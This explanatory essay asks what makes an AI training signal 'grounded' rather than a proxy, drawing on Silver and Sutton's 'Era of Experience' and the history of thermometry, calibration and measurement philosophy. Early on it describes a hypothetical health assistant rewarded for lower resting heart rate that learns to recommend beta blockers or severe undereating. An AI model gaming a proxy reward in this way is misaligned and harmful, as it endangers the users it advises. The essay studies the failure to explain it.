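# What makes a feedback signal grounded in the world rather than a proxy

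## What is a feedback signal, and what does it mean to call one grounded?

A feedback signal is any information that a training process uses to adjust a learning system, such as a sensor reading, a human rater's grade, a test program's pass or fail result, or a record of what happened after the system acted. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on these signals because they can rarely write down what they want in a form a computer can use. They want sound medical advice or a stronger alloy, but they train on a number they can obtain. In 2025 two leading researchers argued that the best of these numbers are "grounded", meaning roughly that they come from the world rather than from someone's opinion, and that AI will go far beyond human knowledge only by learning from them. Whether that is right depends on what connects a number to what people take it to measure, an old question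 in the science and philosophy of measurement.

### A health assistant and its reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, imagine an AI assistant that reads data from a user's wristband and gives health advice. They suggest a reward that combines resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels. In a simpler version, the reward depends only on resting heart rate, the number of beats per minute when the user is sitting still. Fit people tend to have a lower resting heart rate, so a developer might reasonably choose this measure.

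The assistant is the learner. It contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine how likely it is to give each piece of advice. The reward is a number that arrives after the advice, and training changes the parameters to make that number larger. If the user's resting heart rate was 70 before the advice and 66 a month later, the reward is 4. The target is what the developer and the user want to learn about from the signal, here the user's health. A wristband can't measure health directly, so heart rate serves as a proxy. The word "proxy" usually means a quantity that people use in place of the target because it is easier to get.

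This kind of training is called reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, describes it as trial and error towards a reward that the person training the model sets. Suppose the assistant can recommend either a local gym or a health podcast, and at first recommends each half the time. Over many users, the gym brings an average reward of 4 and the podcast 0, so the overall average is 2. A common family of methods compares each reward with that average. The gym's average reward is 2 above it, so the update makes the assistant more likely to recommend the gym and less likely to recommend the podcast, whose average reward is 2 below. After enough rounds, the assistant recommends the gym almost every time.

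That calculation includes neither the user's health nor the reason the heart rate fell. Suppose the assistant, which must sometimes try new things to learn, suggests a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and the average reward is 10. The same arithmetic now favours the drug over the gym. The drug would be appropriate for some heart patients, but a healthy user would just get a lower heart rate and perhaps some fatigue. Severe undereating can also slow the heart, so an assistant that happened to recommend it would be rewarded in the same way.

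Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In its popular form, the law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a goal.

Some feedback signals are labels rather than rewards. A label is an answer or a grade that someone attaches to an example, as when a physician reads the assistant's advice and marks it sound or unsound. Developers can train on labels directly, by pushing the system's output towards whatever is labelled correct. They can also use labels to build a reward, as they often have for chatbots. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

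The whole approach rests on an assumption that Sutton put forward in 2004 as the reward hypothesis. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes it as the claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In symbols, the learner maximises E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …], where each r is the reward at one step and E is the average over possible outcomes. Lecture slides from McGill University give the examples of an animal minimising hunger, a Go program maximising wins and a kitchen robot maximising cleanliness. A program can compute a win from the board because the rules of Go define it, but cleanliness has no such definition, so the developer has to choose something to count, such as dark spots in a camera image. Even if the reward hypothesis is true, it guarantees only that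 some reward expresses the goal, not that the developer has built that reward.

### Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards

David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* as a chapter for an MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*, and circulated it as a preprint. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that mastered the board game Go. Sutton and Andrew Barto received the Turing Award in 2025 for their early work on reinforcement learning.

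Silver and Sutton object that language models are usually trained on judgments made before anyone has seen the consequences. An expert decides whether the system's proposal is good, or picks the best of several, as when a rater approves a cake recipe that nobody has baked. They call this "prejudgement" and argue that it puts a ceiling on performance, because a rater who doesn't realise how good a proposal is will mark it down, and training will steer the system away from it. In their example, a system that learned from human answers 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. To move beyond those explanations, either system would have had to make hypotheses, run experiments and observe the results.

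As a remedy, they propose grounded rewards, which they define as "signals that arise from the environment itself". A language tutor could use exam results, and an agent (an AI system that takes actions) with the goal of reducing global warming could use measured carbon dioxide levels. For a system that looks for stronger materials, they suggest the output of a materials simulator, such as tensile strength (how much pull a material withstands before it breaks) or Young's modulus (how stiff it is). People can also supply grounded rewards, provided they report on consequences. For example, a user could say whether the cake was tasty, how tiring the exercise was, or how much the headache hurts. They also say the world abounds with quantities such as cost, error rates, hunger, profit, sales, likes, income, stocks, crop yields, economic indicators and energy consumption.

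Such systems are appealing partly because of their earlier successes. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. It was rewarded for getting proofs correct (Harris, 2025, *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*). Silver and Sutton concede that the earlier successes came from closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, and that reinforcement learning had not extended to open-ended problems in the real world. The abundance of grounded signals is supposed to make that extension possible.

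Silver and Sutton have since committed their careers to the idea. The preprint described the shift to learning from experience as imminent, and the abstract of Silver's talk in Cambridge that November, *The Era of Experience* (2025), called it "inevitable". Silver left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company which, by Kahn's account, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he offers another thought experiment, in which a language model released into a world that believes the earth is flat, with no way to interact with that world, remains a flat-earther however much it improves its own code. Yet he plans to put agents inside simulations. Sutton has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It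 Again*, he and Javed hold that the world is massively more complex than any simulator. The two positions are compatible, since an agent can learn a good deal in a simulator despite its limits, but they suggest that Silver and Sutton would draw the edge of "the environment" in their definition in somewhat different places.

Developers have practical reasons to want a simulator. Harris reports a panel in Heidelberg in September 2025 at which the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting a learning system steer the magnets of the Large Hadron Collider, where one bad mistake would send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Another panellist, Kyle Cranmer, added that even harmless experiments on a physical system take time and money, whereas a game of Go takes little of either. Silver, also on the panel, agreed that the method belongs where mistakes are small. The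 danger, time and money involved in acting on the real world push developers back towards signals that are easier to obtain.

### Three meanings of the word

Silver and Sutton's text supports at least three readings of "grounded". On a causal reading, a signal is grounded if events in the environment produce it. On a temporal reading, it is grounded if it arrives after the action's consequences, as their complaint about prejudgement suggests. On an evidential reading, it is grounded if it is good evidence about the target, so that a system that earns more of it is actually doing better. Silver and Sutton need the evidential reading, because they expect grounded rewards to yield better recipes, fitness advice and medication. But they define grounding only by the signal's source, and their argument against raters is mostly about timing.

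The beta blocker example shows how these meanings of "grounded" differ. The signal is grounded causally, because the drug really does slow the user's heart and the wristband registers real pulses. It is also grounded temporally, because the reading comes a month after the advice. Yet the lower number is no evidence that the user is healthier. The wristband still measures heart rate accurately, and nobody has cheated. But the connection between heart rate and health, which held well enough among people who lowered their heart rates by exercising, fails when a drug lowers the heart rate instead.

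Adding sleep duration and activity levels, as Silver and Sutton suggest, would make this failure less likely, since a tired user on beta blockers might well move less. But sedatives lengthen sleep, so we would still have to ask whether the combined score tracks health. In the evidential sense, calling a signal "grounded" is also incomplete until we specify what it is evidence of. The same wristband reading can be grounded with respect to heart rate but not health.

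A judgement can also be good evidence when it comes before the consequences. A physician who reads the advice to take a beta blocker will reject it before anyone swallows a pill. This is prejudgement by Silver and Sutton's definition, but the physician is right. The physician's opinion is based on what happened to earlier patients, though not on the consequences of this particular advice. Silver and Sutton can reply that such experience is missing exactly when a system proposes something new, and cite AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. This is a strong argument against relying on raters alone. But the ceiling argument is about good actions that raters fail to reward. It doesn't address how often a signal from the environment rewards bad actions, which is the failure in the beta blocker case.

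The causal reading is also difficult to apply, because it depends on what counts as the environment. A materials simulator computes tensile strength without anyone stretching metal. It uses equations that people wrote, and any errors in them carry over to the result. If simulators are excluded from the environment, one of Silver and Sutton's own examples is ungrounded. Reinforcement learning usually counts as environment everything outside the learner that responds to its actions, which includes the simulator but also the rater who reads recipes. Under that definition, the causal sense excludes hardly any feedback signal. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes roughly this broad view. It argues that an agent can tell good from bad only through grounding, and its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Silver and Sutton consider ungrounded.

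Timing is a matter of degree, because an action's consequences keep arriving. Likes are on Silver and Sutton's list, but a user may like a piece of advice on reading it, well before following it. That is still prejudgement, by a layman instead of an expert. A report that a cake was tasty comes after the eating but long before any effect on the eater's weight. Likewise, a month of heart-rate readings comes decades before the heart disease that the advice was meant to prevent. Whoever sets up the training has to decide when to measure the consequences.

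That decision is a human judgement, and so is the choice of heart rate. A developer who rewards a lower resting heart rate has judged in advance that lower is better, for every piece of advice the assistant will give. The prejudgement has moved from individual recommendations to the choice of signal. Silver and Sutton compare this risk to people "gaming the system" when someone sets them a goal. They would let users' feedback adjust how the reward combines its signals, but they grant that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want.

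The signals on their list, and the expert ratings they contrast with them, fall into four kinds that differ a good deal in how closely they are tied to their targets. Physical sensors supply heart rates and carbon dioxide levels. Human labels include the physician's verdict on the advice and the user's report on the cake, though the latter comes later. Verifiers are procedures that check an output automatically, such as the proof checker behind AlphaProof or a software test suite. The materials simulator is similar, since a program computes the score there too. Recorded outcomes, such as exam results, sales and profit, are numbers that an institution has already produced from events before the learner receives them.

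## How can anyone tell that an instrument measures what it is meant to?

A user who doubts the wristband's heart rate can count their own pulse, but most quantities allow no such check. Nobody perceives the charge of an electron or the temperature inside a furnace. People infer these quantities from things they can see, such as a drifting oil drop or a column of mercury, and to test the inference they would apparently need to know the quantity already. Philosophers call this the coordination problem because it concerns how to coordinate a term in a theory with a procedure that people can carry out. If the problem has no solution, then no signal, including a thermometer reading, is grounded in the evidential sense.

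### The circle in the thermometer

In a 2004 book on the thermometer, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang analyzed what he called the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, breaks it into four steps. Somebody wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature. They can't observe X directly, so they infer it from a quantity Y that they can observe, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), that gives the temperature for each height. But to discover or test f by experiment, they would need values of both X and Y, and the thermometer was supposed to supply the values of X.

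Instrument makers got going anyway. They marked the tube where ice melted and where water boiled, called these points 0 and 100, and divided the distance evenly. The even division is itself a guess about f. It assumes that the liquid rises by the same amount for every equal increase in temperature, and different liquids can't all do that, as these readings in the same surroundings show:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
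|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at the ends of the scale because their makers set them to agree there. When the mercury thermometer reads halfway up the scale, the water thermometer reads 24 degrees lower. Water shrinks slightly as it warms from 0 to about 4 degrees and only then begins to expand, but people used thermometers to discover this, so blaming the water for the gap assumes that those thermometers were right.

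Even the end marks on a thermometer were hard to establish. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 because the boiling points marked on the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. The temperature of the steam above boiling water turned out to be a more reliable standard, provided the pressure was specified and the vessel was suitable.

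De Luc also tried to find out which liquid measured temperature correctly. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, mixed in an insulated vessel, must end up exactly halfway between the two temperatures, at 40 on his 80-degree scale. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and he concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. He was assuming that a given amount of water always takes the same heat to warm by one degree. The chemist John Dalton thought that water's capacity for heat changed with temperature and that the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who held a rival theory of heat, thought they were cooler. Settling the matter would have required measuring how much heat water absorbs at each temperature, which requires a thermometer. Pierre-Simon Laplace later used a theory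 of caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, to derive that air thermometers were superior, but the derivation relied on assumptions about the caloric in each molecule that nobody could check.

The same circle appears outside the study of heat. Tal (2013) gives the example of mass in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*. Physicists test a theory of mass by measuring masses, but they rely on a theory of how mass relates to force and motion to decide whether a method measures mass.

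### Regnault's narrower question

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without any theory of heat. He asked which types had thermometers that agreed with one another, a property he called comparability, rather than which type showed the true temperature. If a type is accurate, two thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same bath, even if they differ in some detail of construction.

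Mercury thermometers failed. Regnault made them with four kinds of glass and compared each with an air thermometer. They all agreed at 100 degrees, but not above it. The table shows how many degrees each one read above or below the air thermometer:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
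| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 300 | +5.72 | +1.08 | – | – |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | – | – |

The glass of a mercury thermometer also expands when heated, and different kinds of glass expand differently, so two good mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees at 350 degrees. Regnault's air thermometer holds air in a bulb and gives the temperature from the air's pressure. He compared two that held different amounts of air, with pressures of 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point. At the hottest point of the test, the pressures were 1,697 and 1,297 millimetres, which he converted to 339.68 and 339.39 degrees, a difference of 0.29 degrees. Thermometers filled with other gases did not always match the air thermometer. One containing a sulfurous gas read almost 3 degrees lower at about 320 degrees.

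The test needs only one premise about temperature, that a real property has no more than one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. It assumes far less than De Luc's premise about water, so when mercury thermometers disagree, little besides the thermometers could be at fault.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because all air thermometers could agree with each other and still read too low in the middle of the scale. Regnault also had no guarantee that only one type would pass. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers might each have passed while still disagreeing with one another, or every type might have failed. He had good reason to drop mercury for high temperatures, but he hadn't proved that air expands evenly.

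### Definitions and conventions

Some philosophers have held that there is no need to prove that an instrument measures what it is meant to. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. All the existing gauges broke, so he had to invent new ones, with nothing to check them against at the top of the range. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning those used to measure it. This view became known as operationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman held that length by metre stick and length by timing a beam of light are strictly two concepts. They can share a name for practical purposes as long as the two methods give the same numbers where both work. On this view a mercury thermometer measures mercury-temperature, an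 alcohol thermometer measures alcohol-temperature, and there is no law f left to discover.

That removes the circularity, but it also makes error impossible. If the method defines the quantity, the method is automatically valid, and even a bad thermometer perfectly measures the quantity it defines. Since Regnault's mercury readings depended on the glass, a strict operationalist would also need one temperature for crystal and another for green glass. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that such a science could never become simple or unified, because its laws can link a quantity to many others only if it is the same quantity throughout. Bridgman also never settled what counts as an operation. If pencil-and-paper calculation counts, nearly every concept meets the requirement, but if only work with instruments counts, useful parts of theoretical physics fail it. He later conceded that his famous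 sentence went too far when taken out of context. His warning that a concept may not apply outside the range where people first measured it seems sound even without the doctrine.

Conventionalists kept the idea that people must decide something before they can measure, but they didn't reduce a quantity's meaning to the method. In 1896, the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach discussed the choice of thermometer liquid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that he thought "equal temperature intervals" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard fluid, so there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics, similarly argued that no experiment could verify that a measuring rod keeps its length when moved, because a universal force might stretch the rod and everything else in the same proportion. He therefore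 treated the statement that the rod keeps its length as a rule for using the word "length", neither true nor false, and called such rules coordinative definitions.

Some conventions are arbitrary, such as the choice between inches and centimetres. But Tal points out that the choice of air over mercury depended on detailed experiments about which thermometers gave reproducible results. If a committee had simply voted for mercury, two mercury thermometers that both counted as correct would have differed by nearly 5 degrees at 300 degrees. Conventionalism also makes progress hard to explain. Scientists can usually explain why a new standard is better than the one it replaces, but replacing one arbitrary rule with another would not be an improvement.

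In *The Problem of Coordination*, a chapter of his 2008 book *Scientific Representation*, Bas van Fraassen draws a further difficulty from Reichenbach's early work. A coordinative definition is supposed to attach a mathematical term to a physical thing, for instance "length" to a rigid rod. This requires people to pick out the rigid rods. But a rod is rigid if its length stays the same, so the definition already uses the concept it was meant to introduce.

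### Starting with a bad thermometer

Operationalists and conventionalists both look for a first step that depends on no earlier measurement. This is a form of foundationalism, the view that some beliefs justify themselves and all others rest on them. Coherentists think no belief justifies itself, and that beliefs are justified by belonging to a system whose parts support one another. In Chang's version of coherentism, the system improves over time through what he calls epistemic iteration. Scientists adopt a standard they have no final reason to trust, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old one.

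People first judged temperature by their own sense of hot and cold. They noticed that liquids expanded when things felt hotter, and used this to build thermoscopes, which show that one thing is warmer than another but not by how many degrees. At first the only reason to trust a thermoscope was that it roughly matched sensation. But a cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, while a thermoscope shows the opposite. People came to trust the thermoscope over sensation because its results were more consistent across places and observers. Thermometers with numbered scales then allowed finer comparisons, which eventually revealed the faults of mercury as a thermometer liquid.

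Regnault's apparatus contains a small example of the same reasoning. Some of the air in his air thermometer sat in thin connecting tubes, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, the type he was discrediting. NYU lists several reasons why this was legitimate: there was little air in the tubes, mercury and air thermometers agreed well at moderate temperatures, and he was testing whether the final readings agreed, however he had arrived at them.

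The procedure also worked at low temperatures. To find the temperature at which mercury freezes, the English chemist Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury keeps shrinking regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later investigated the same temperature with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, a junction of two metals whose voltage depends on temperature. The results converged at around −40°C. Granados Mateo stresses that no single instrument served as the foundation, and that the fallible standards supported one another.

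Van Fraassen describes this kind of history from two positions. From above, using today's physics, we can say that the early instruments responded to what we now call temperature, and we can explain why air was a better choice than mercury. From within, using only what people knew at the time, we can't give that explanation, but we can see a series of reasonable adjustments that each made the instruments and theories fit together better. Van Fraassen argues that scientists can't settle what temperature is independently of what counts as measuring it, so they refine both answers together. This circularity seems to be a problem only if we insist on starting without presuppositions.

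However, today's physics can't provide an independent check on those early thermometers, because it was tested with instruments developed from them.

### Coherent and wrong

Instruments and the judgments based on them can all be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Suppose every thermometer maker lived in a mountain town where water boils at 95°C, and none of them knew that pressure affects the boiling point. They would all mark the boiling point as 100. Their thermometers would agree, and the local doctors would learn which reading indicates a fever, but every thermometer would show 40 when the temperature was 38. Buying more thermometers in the town would never reveal the error, because they would all be marked the same way.

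Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, measured high temperatures in furnaces by how much a piece of clay shrank. His critics rejected his figures and preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to NYU's account of Chang's reading, each of their standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Wedgwood's figures were indeed far too high, but it isn't obvious that agreement among three unproven methods is enough to reject another.

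Chang accepts much of the objection. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, quotes him as holding that scientific progress can't mean getting closer to the truth, because we can't reach truth in the sense of correspondence to reality. On this view, later measurements are better by standards internal to the practice, such as consistency and precision. That is hard to accept for anyone who has to rely on a measurement, such as a patient who wants to know whether she has a fever, and not only whether her thermometer agrees with others.

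### Avogadro's constant

Isaac agrees with Chang and van Fraassen about the history and argues that it is compatible with realism, the view that successful measurements represent features of the world that don't depend on human interests. He counts something as a measurement only if it places things in a space with definite distances, such as the number line. A scale that only ranks things, like the one for the hardness of minerals, doesn't qualify. A successful measurement converges, meaning that methods with different theoretical assumptions give the same value, and is precise, meaning that repeated measurements give values close together.

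His main example is Avogadro's constant, N, the number of particles in a mole (a standard amount of a substance, about 18 grams in the case of water). The French physicist Jean Perrin determined it from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, with the help of Albert Einstein's theory of why they jitter. Robert Millikan, an American physicist, did something quite different. He found the charge of a single electron, e, by watching charged oil drops move through air. The total charge F of a mole of electrons was already known from electrolysis, so he could divide:

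N = F / e ≈ 96,500 coulombs / (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) ≈ 6 × 10²³

A mistake in the theory of Brownian motion would have shifted Perrin's result, which used that motion as evidence, but barely affected Millikan's, where it was only noise. Physicists also obtained similar values for Avogadro's number from the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. In *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers’ Stories*, Coko counts thirteen procedures in Perrin's case for atoms.

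Isaac notes that every one of the methods assumes that matter consists of particles, so their agreement gives that assumption no extra support of the kind he has in mind. But none of them assumes the value of N. He concludes that the value represents a "fixed point", a stable feature of the world that we can characterise by its distances from other fixed points. For example, even if our theory of heat changed radically, the boiling point of water would still lie where it does in relation to the freezing point of oxygen.

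Precision matters to him because it limits how far scientists can create agreement by adjusting their concepts. Astronomers could decide whether Pluto was a planet by redefining "planet", but the distance between two numbers is fixed before anyone measures anything. Repeated readings will come closer together only if there is something stable to measure. In the late nineteenth century, measurements of N had two or three significant figures, and different methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude. Millikan had measured it to four figures by 1911, and by 2014 physicists had measured it to more than nine.

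One objection is that scientists also chose which readings to count. They restricted the boiling point to vessels in which the thermometer gave steady results. Isaac replies that the readings left them no other choice, and that they could not have made any vessel give steady results just by choosing it. That seems right, but if someone selects ten vessels out of a hundred because they agree, that agreement is no longer good evidence. To get good evidence, someone has to test whether those ten still agree the next week in another laboratory.

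### What a coherentist can say

Van Fraassen's account of the Avogadro story is less hostile to Isaac's than one might expect. In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, van Fraassen (2008) argues that Perrin was completing the empirical grounding of the kinetic theory, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of molecules. He was not trying to prove that atoms exist, which he took for granted. The standard for this grounding comes from the mathematician Hermann Weyl. Scientists must be able to determine every significant quantity in a theory from observations, using the theory's own equations where necessary, and different ways of determining it must give the same value. Perrin's calculations treated molecules as hard elastic spheres, an assumption physicists already had reason to think was false.

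A theory can fail this test of coherence because the system includes the results of measurements, which nobody gets to choose. The kinetic theory failed it several times. In the 1820s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulfur vapour, and his results seemed irreconcilable with Avogadro's hypothesis about gases. Later, the simplest model predicted a ratio of 1.67 between two heat capacities of a gas, but experiments gave 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell added rotation to the molecules, but this didn't help, and in 1860 he wrote that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis".

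Both philosophers agree that the world can make a measurement practice fail, but they disagree about what people may conclude when it doesn't. Perrin suggested a way of stating his result that avoids the question of atoms. If one law gives N in terms of measurements on radium and another gives it in terms of measurements on Brownian grains, we can set the two expressions equal and eliminate N, which leaves a relation between things we can observe. Whether that relation holds doesn't depend on what anyone believes about molecules, and a coherentist has little reason to deny that it is a fact about the world. This seems close to what Isaac needs for his modest realism. But he goes too far in calling precise convergence "incontrovertible" evidence. It is only as good as our reasons for thinking that the methods don't share an error, and those reasons come from theory and from other measurements.

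### When agreement is evidence

Suppose each of 100 thermometers has a typical error of 2 degrees. If the errors are independent, so that one thermometer's error tells us nothing about another's, they tend to cancel, and the average has a typical error of 2/√100, or 0.2 degrees. If the errors are partly shared, they cancel less. For n instruments with typical error σ, where the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of the average is

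σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.25, the average of the 100 thermometers is typically off by about 1 degree, and adding more thermometers won't reduce the error below that. In the mountain town, the thermometers share nearly all of their error, so their readings agree closely but the average is hardly more accurate than a single reading.

It must also have been possible for the instruments to disagree. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agree perfectly at 0 and 100 because their makers set them to, so their agreement at those points is no evidence that they measure temperature correctly. The philosopher Clark Glymour applied this condition to testing in general. The same measurements, interpreted with the same theory, must have had a possible outcome that would have refuted the hypothesis. Van Fraassen illustrates this with the gas law PV = RT, where R is an unknown constant. A single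 reading with a pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30 can't test the law, because setting R to 0.2 makes it fit. If the next reading has a pressure of 3, a volume of 1 and a temperature of 15, R is 0.2 again, and the law has passed a test. Had the temperature been 11, R would have been about 0.27, and no single constant would have fitted both readings.

This also explains why agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the measurements are precise. Two unrelated methods could easily agree to the nearest power of ten by luck, but they are very unlikely to agree to four significant figures that way. If they do, either they are measuring the same thing or their errors are linked. A shared theory can link them, as can a common calibration reference or an experimenter who keeps looking for mistakes until the result matches the accepted value.

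The best cases combine methods that have very little in common. Isaac cites the sensitivity of the eye's receptors to different wavelengths of light. Nineteenth-century researchers inferred it from how people matched colours, and twentieth-century physiologists measured how fast nerves fired in retinal tissue, for example from cows. The two sets of results agree closely, and it's hard to think of a mistake about human judgement that would also distort measurements of a cow's nerve cells.

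Even close agreement between instruments doesn't show that they measure the quantity people were looking for. A finger on the pulse, a wristband and an electrocardiogram will all agree on a user's heart rate, and they will agree just as well after a beta blocker has slowed it.

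## How does an instrument's reading become a measured value?

A wristband and an electrocardiogram record different signals, which can be compared only after someone converts both into a heart rate. The wristband shines light on the skin and records how much comes back, which varies as blood pulses through the vessels. The electrocardiogram records small voltages across the chest. To get beats per minute from either signal, a program has to decide which bumps in the trace are heartbeats and which come from a moving arm. According to the model-based account of measurement, every measurement includes a step like this, in which people use a model of the instrument to infer a value from its reading.

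### Indications and outcomes

Tal, one of the account's main proponents, uses "indication" for the final state of the instrument, such as the height of a mercury column, the digits on a display or the marks on a questionnaire. A measurement outcome is a claim about the object being measured, usually with a unit and an uncertainty. For example, "The display shows 38.6" reports an indication, while "The patient's temperature is 38.9°C, give or take 0.1" is an outcome.

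The two numbers can differ without anyone misreading anything. Suppose a thermometer starts at room temperature, 22 degrees, and after 40 seconds in the patient's mouth it shows 38.6. A nurse who assumes that it has finished warming up will report 38.6. But suppose the manufacturer knows that the gap between thermometer and patient shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.72) every 10 seconds. After 40 seconds, e⁻⁴ or 1.8% of the original gap remains, so the patient's temperature is

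(38.6 − 22 × e⁻⁴) / (1 − e⁻⁴) ≈ 38.9

The nurse and the manufacturer have the same indication but different models of the thermometer, and so they get different outcomes.

The measured value also depends on what people want to measure, which measurement scientists call the measurand. The philosophy site Elucidations gives the example of a ruler taken to a place 20°C hotter. A one-metre steel ruler would grow by about 0.24 millimetres, so a steel bar that reaches exactly to its last mark is about 1000.24 millimetres long in the heat. But if the measurand is the bar's length at the original temperature, the answer is 1000.00 millimetres, because the bar has expanded as much as the ruler. A machinist who wants the bar to fit a part in the cool workshop needs the second number.

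Mari and Giordani, in *Modeling measurement*, use the model to settle a long-standing dispute about whether measured quantities have true values. To find the area of a sheet of paper, for example, people treat it as a rectangle, measure two sides and multiply, which for a sheet of 21.0 by 29.7 centimetres gives 623.7 square centimetres. No real sheet is a perfect rectangle. Mari and Giordani propose that the product of the sides is the true area of the rectangle in the model, and that uncertainty covers both how far the rectangle differs from the paper and how well we know the rectangle's sides. A realist can therefore still use the word "true", though it applies primarily to the model.

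Measurement outcomes depend on models, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two requirements that limit a measurer's freedom to pick whichever model gives the answer they want. First, the model's assumptions must fit with background theory about the quantity, since otherwise there is no reason to think the instrument measures that quantity and not another. Second, the outcomes must agree across different instruments, environments and models. This agreement makes it reasonable to attribute the value to the object, because without it the number may come from a quirk of one instrument.

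Regnault's mercury thermometers gave readings that varied with the glass. These readings were indications, which can differ between instruments even at the same temperature. Someone could correct them by measuring how much each glass expands, then check whether the corrected values, the outcomes, matched the air thermometer. A match would be evidence for the outcomes only if the corrections had not been chosen to produce it.

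Anyone can also cheat by widening the uncertainties until two instruments agree. Outcomes of 38.3 and 38.9 conflict if each has an uncertainty of 0.1, but they are compatible if each has an uncertainty of 0.5. Agreement is therefore only impressive when the uncertainties are small and were estimated before the comparison.

All of this applies outside physics too. Nobody can observe changes in the value of gold, so the nineteenth-century economist William Jevons measured them from the prices of many goods. He assumed that the quantity of gold can raise or lower prices in general, and that other changes in individual prices were independent and would average out. If a war made most goods scarce at once, the second assumption would fail, and Jevons would mistake the scarcity for a fall in the value of gold even if every price he used was correct.

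### Calibration

To get from indications to outcomes, people need to know how the instrument responds. The International Vocabulary of Metrology, a dictionary that the main international measurement bodies maintain together, defines calibration as a two-step procedure. According to calibr8's *Terminology*, the documentation for calibration software, the first step establishes how the instrument's indications relate to values that measurement standards provide, including the uncertainties. The second step uses that relation in reverse to get a value from an indication.

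For example, a technician puts a hospital thermometer in a stirred water bath next to a better thermometer. When the better one gives 35.0 degrees, the hospital thermometer shows 35.2. At 41.0 degrees it shows 41.5. If the response is a straight line, then

indication = 1.05 × temperature − 1.55

and so

temperature = (indication + 1.55) / 1.05

A display of 38.6 now corresponds to about 38.2 degrees. The technician never tested the thermometer at 38.2, so the result relies on the assumption that its response is linear between the two tested points. As the water thermometer showed, this assumption can be badly wrong.

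This is a black-box calibration, because the technician treats the thermometer as something that turns temperatures into digits and doesn't ask how. That is fine as long as the thermometer is used under the conditions of the test. A nurse who uses it in a cold ambulance also needs to know how the air affects the reading. In the approach that Tal attributes to Marcel Boumans and Luca Mari, the calibration function relates the values of the quantity, the indications, and outside influences such as air temperature. To include the air, someone has to model how heat leaks out along the thermometer's stem, or test the thermometer in many different rooms. Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, treats the whole procedure as modelling. A more detailed model, which he calls a white-box model, describes the instrument as a set of parts whose behaviour people can study separately.

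*Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement* (2022), a reader's commentary on Tal, makes the fair complaint that his example of calibrating an instrument with gauge blocks "of known lengths" leaves out how anyone made a block of known length. Similarly, somebody must have calibrated the technician's better thermometer.

### A chain of thermometers

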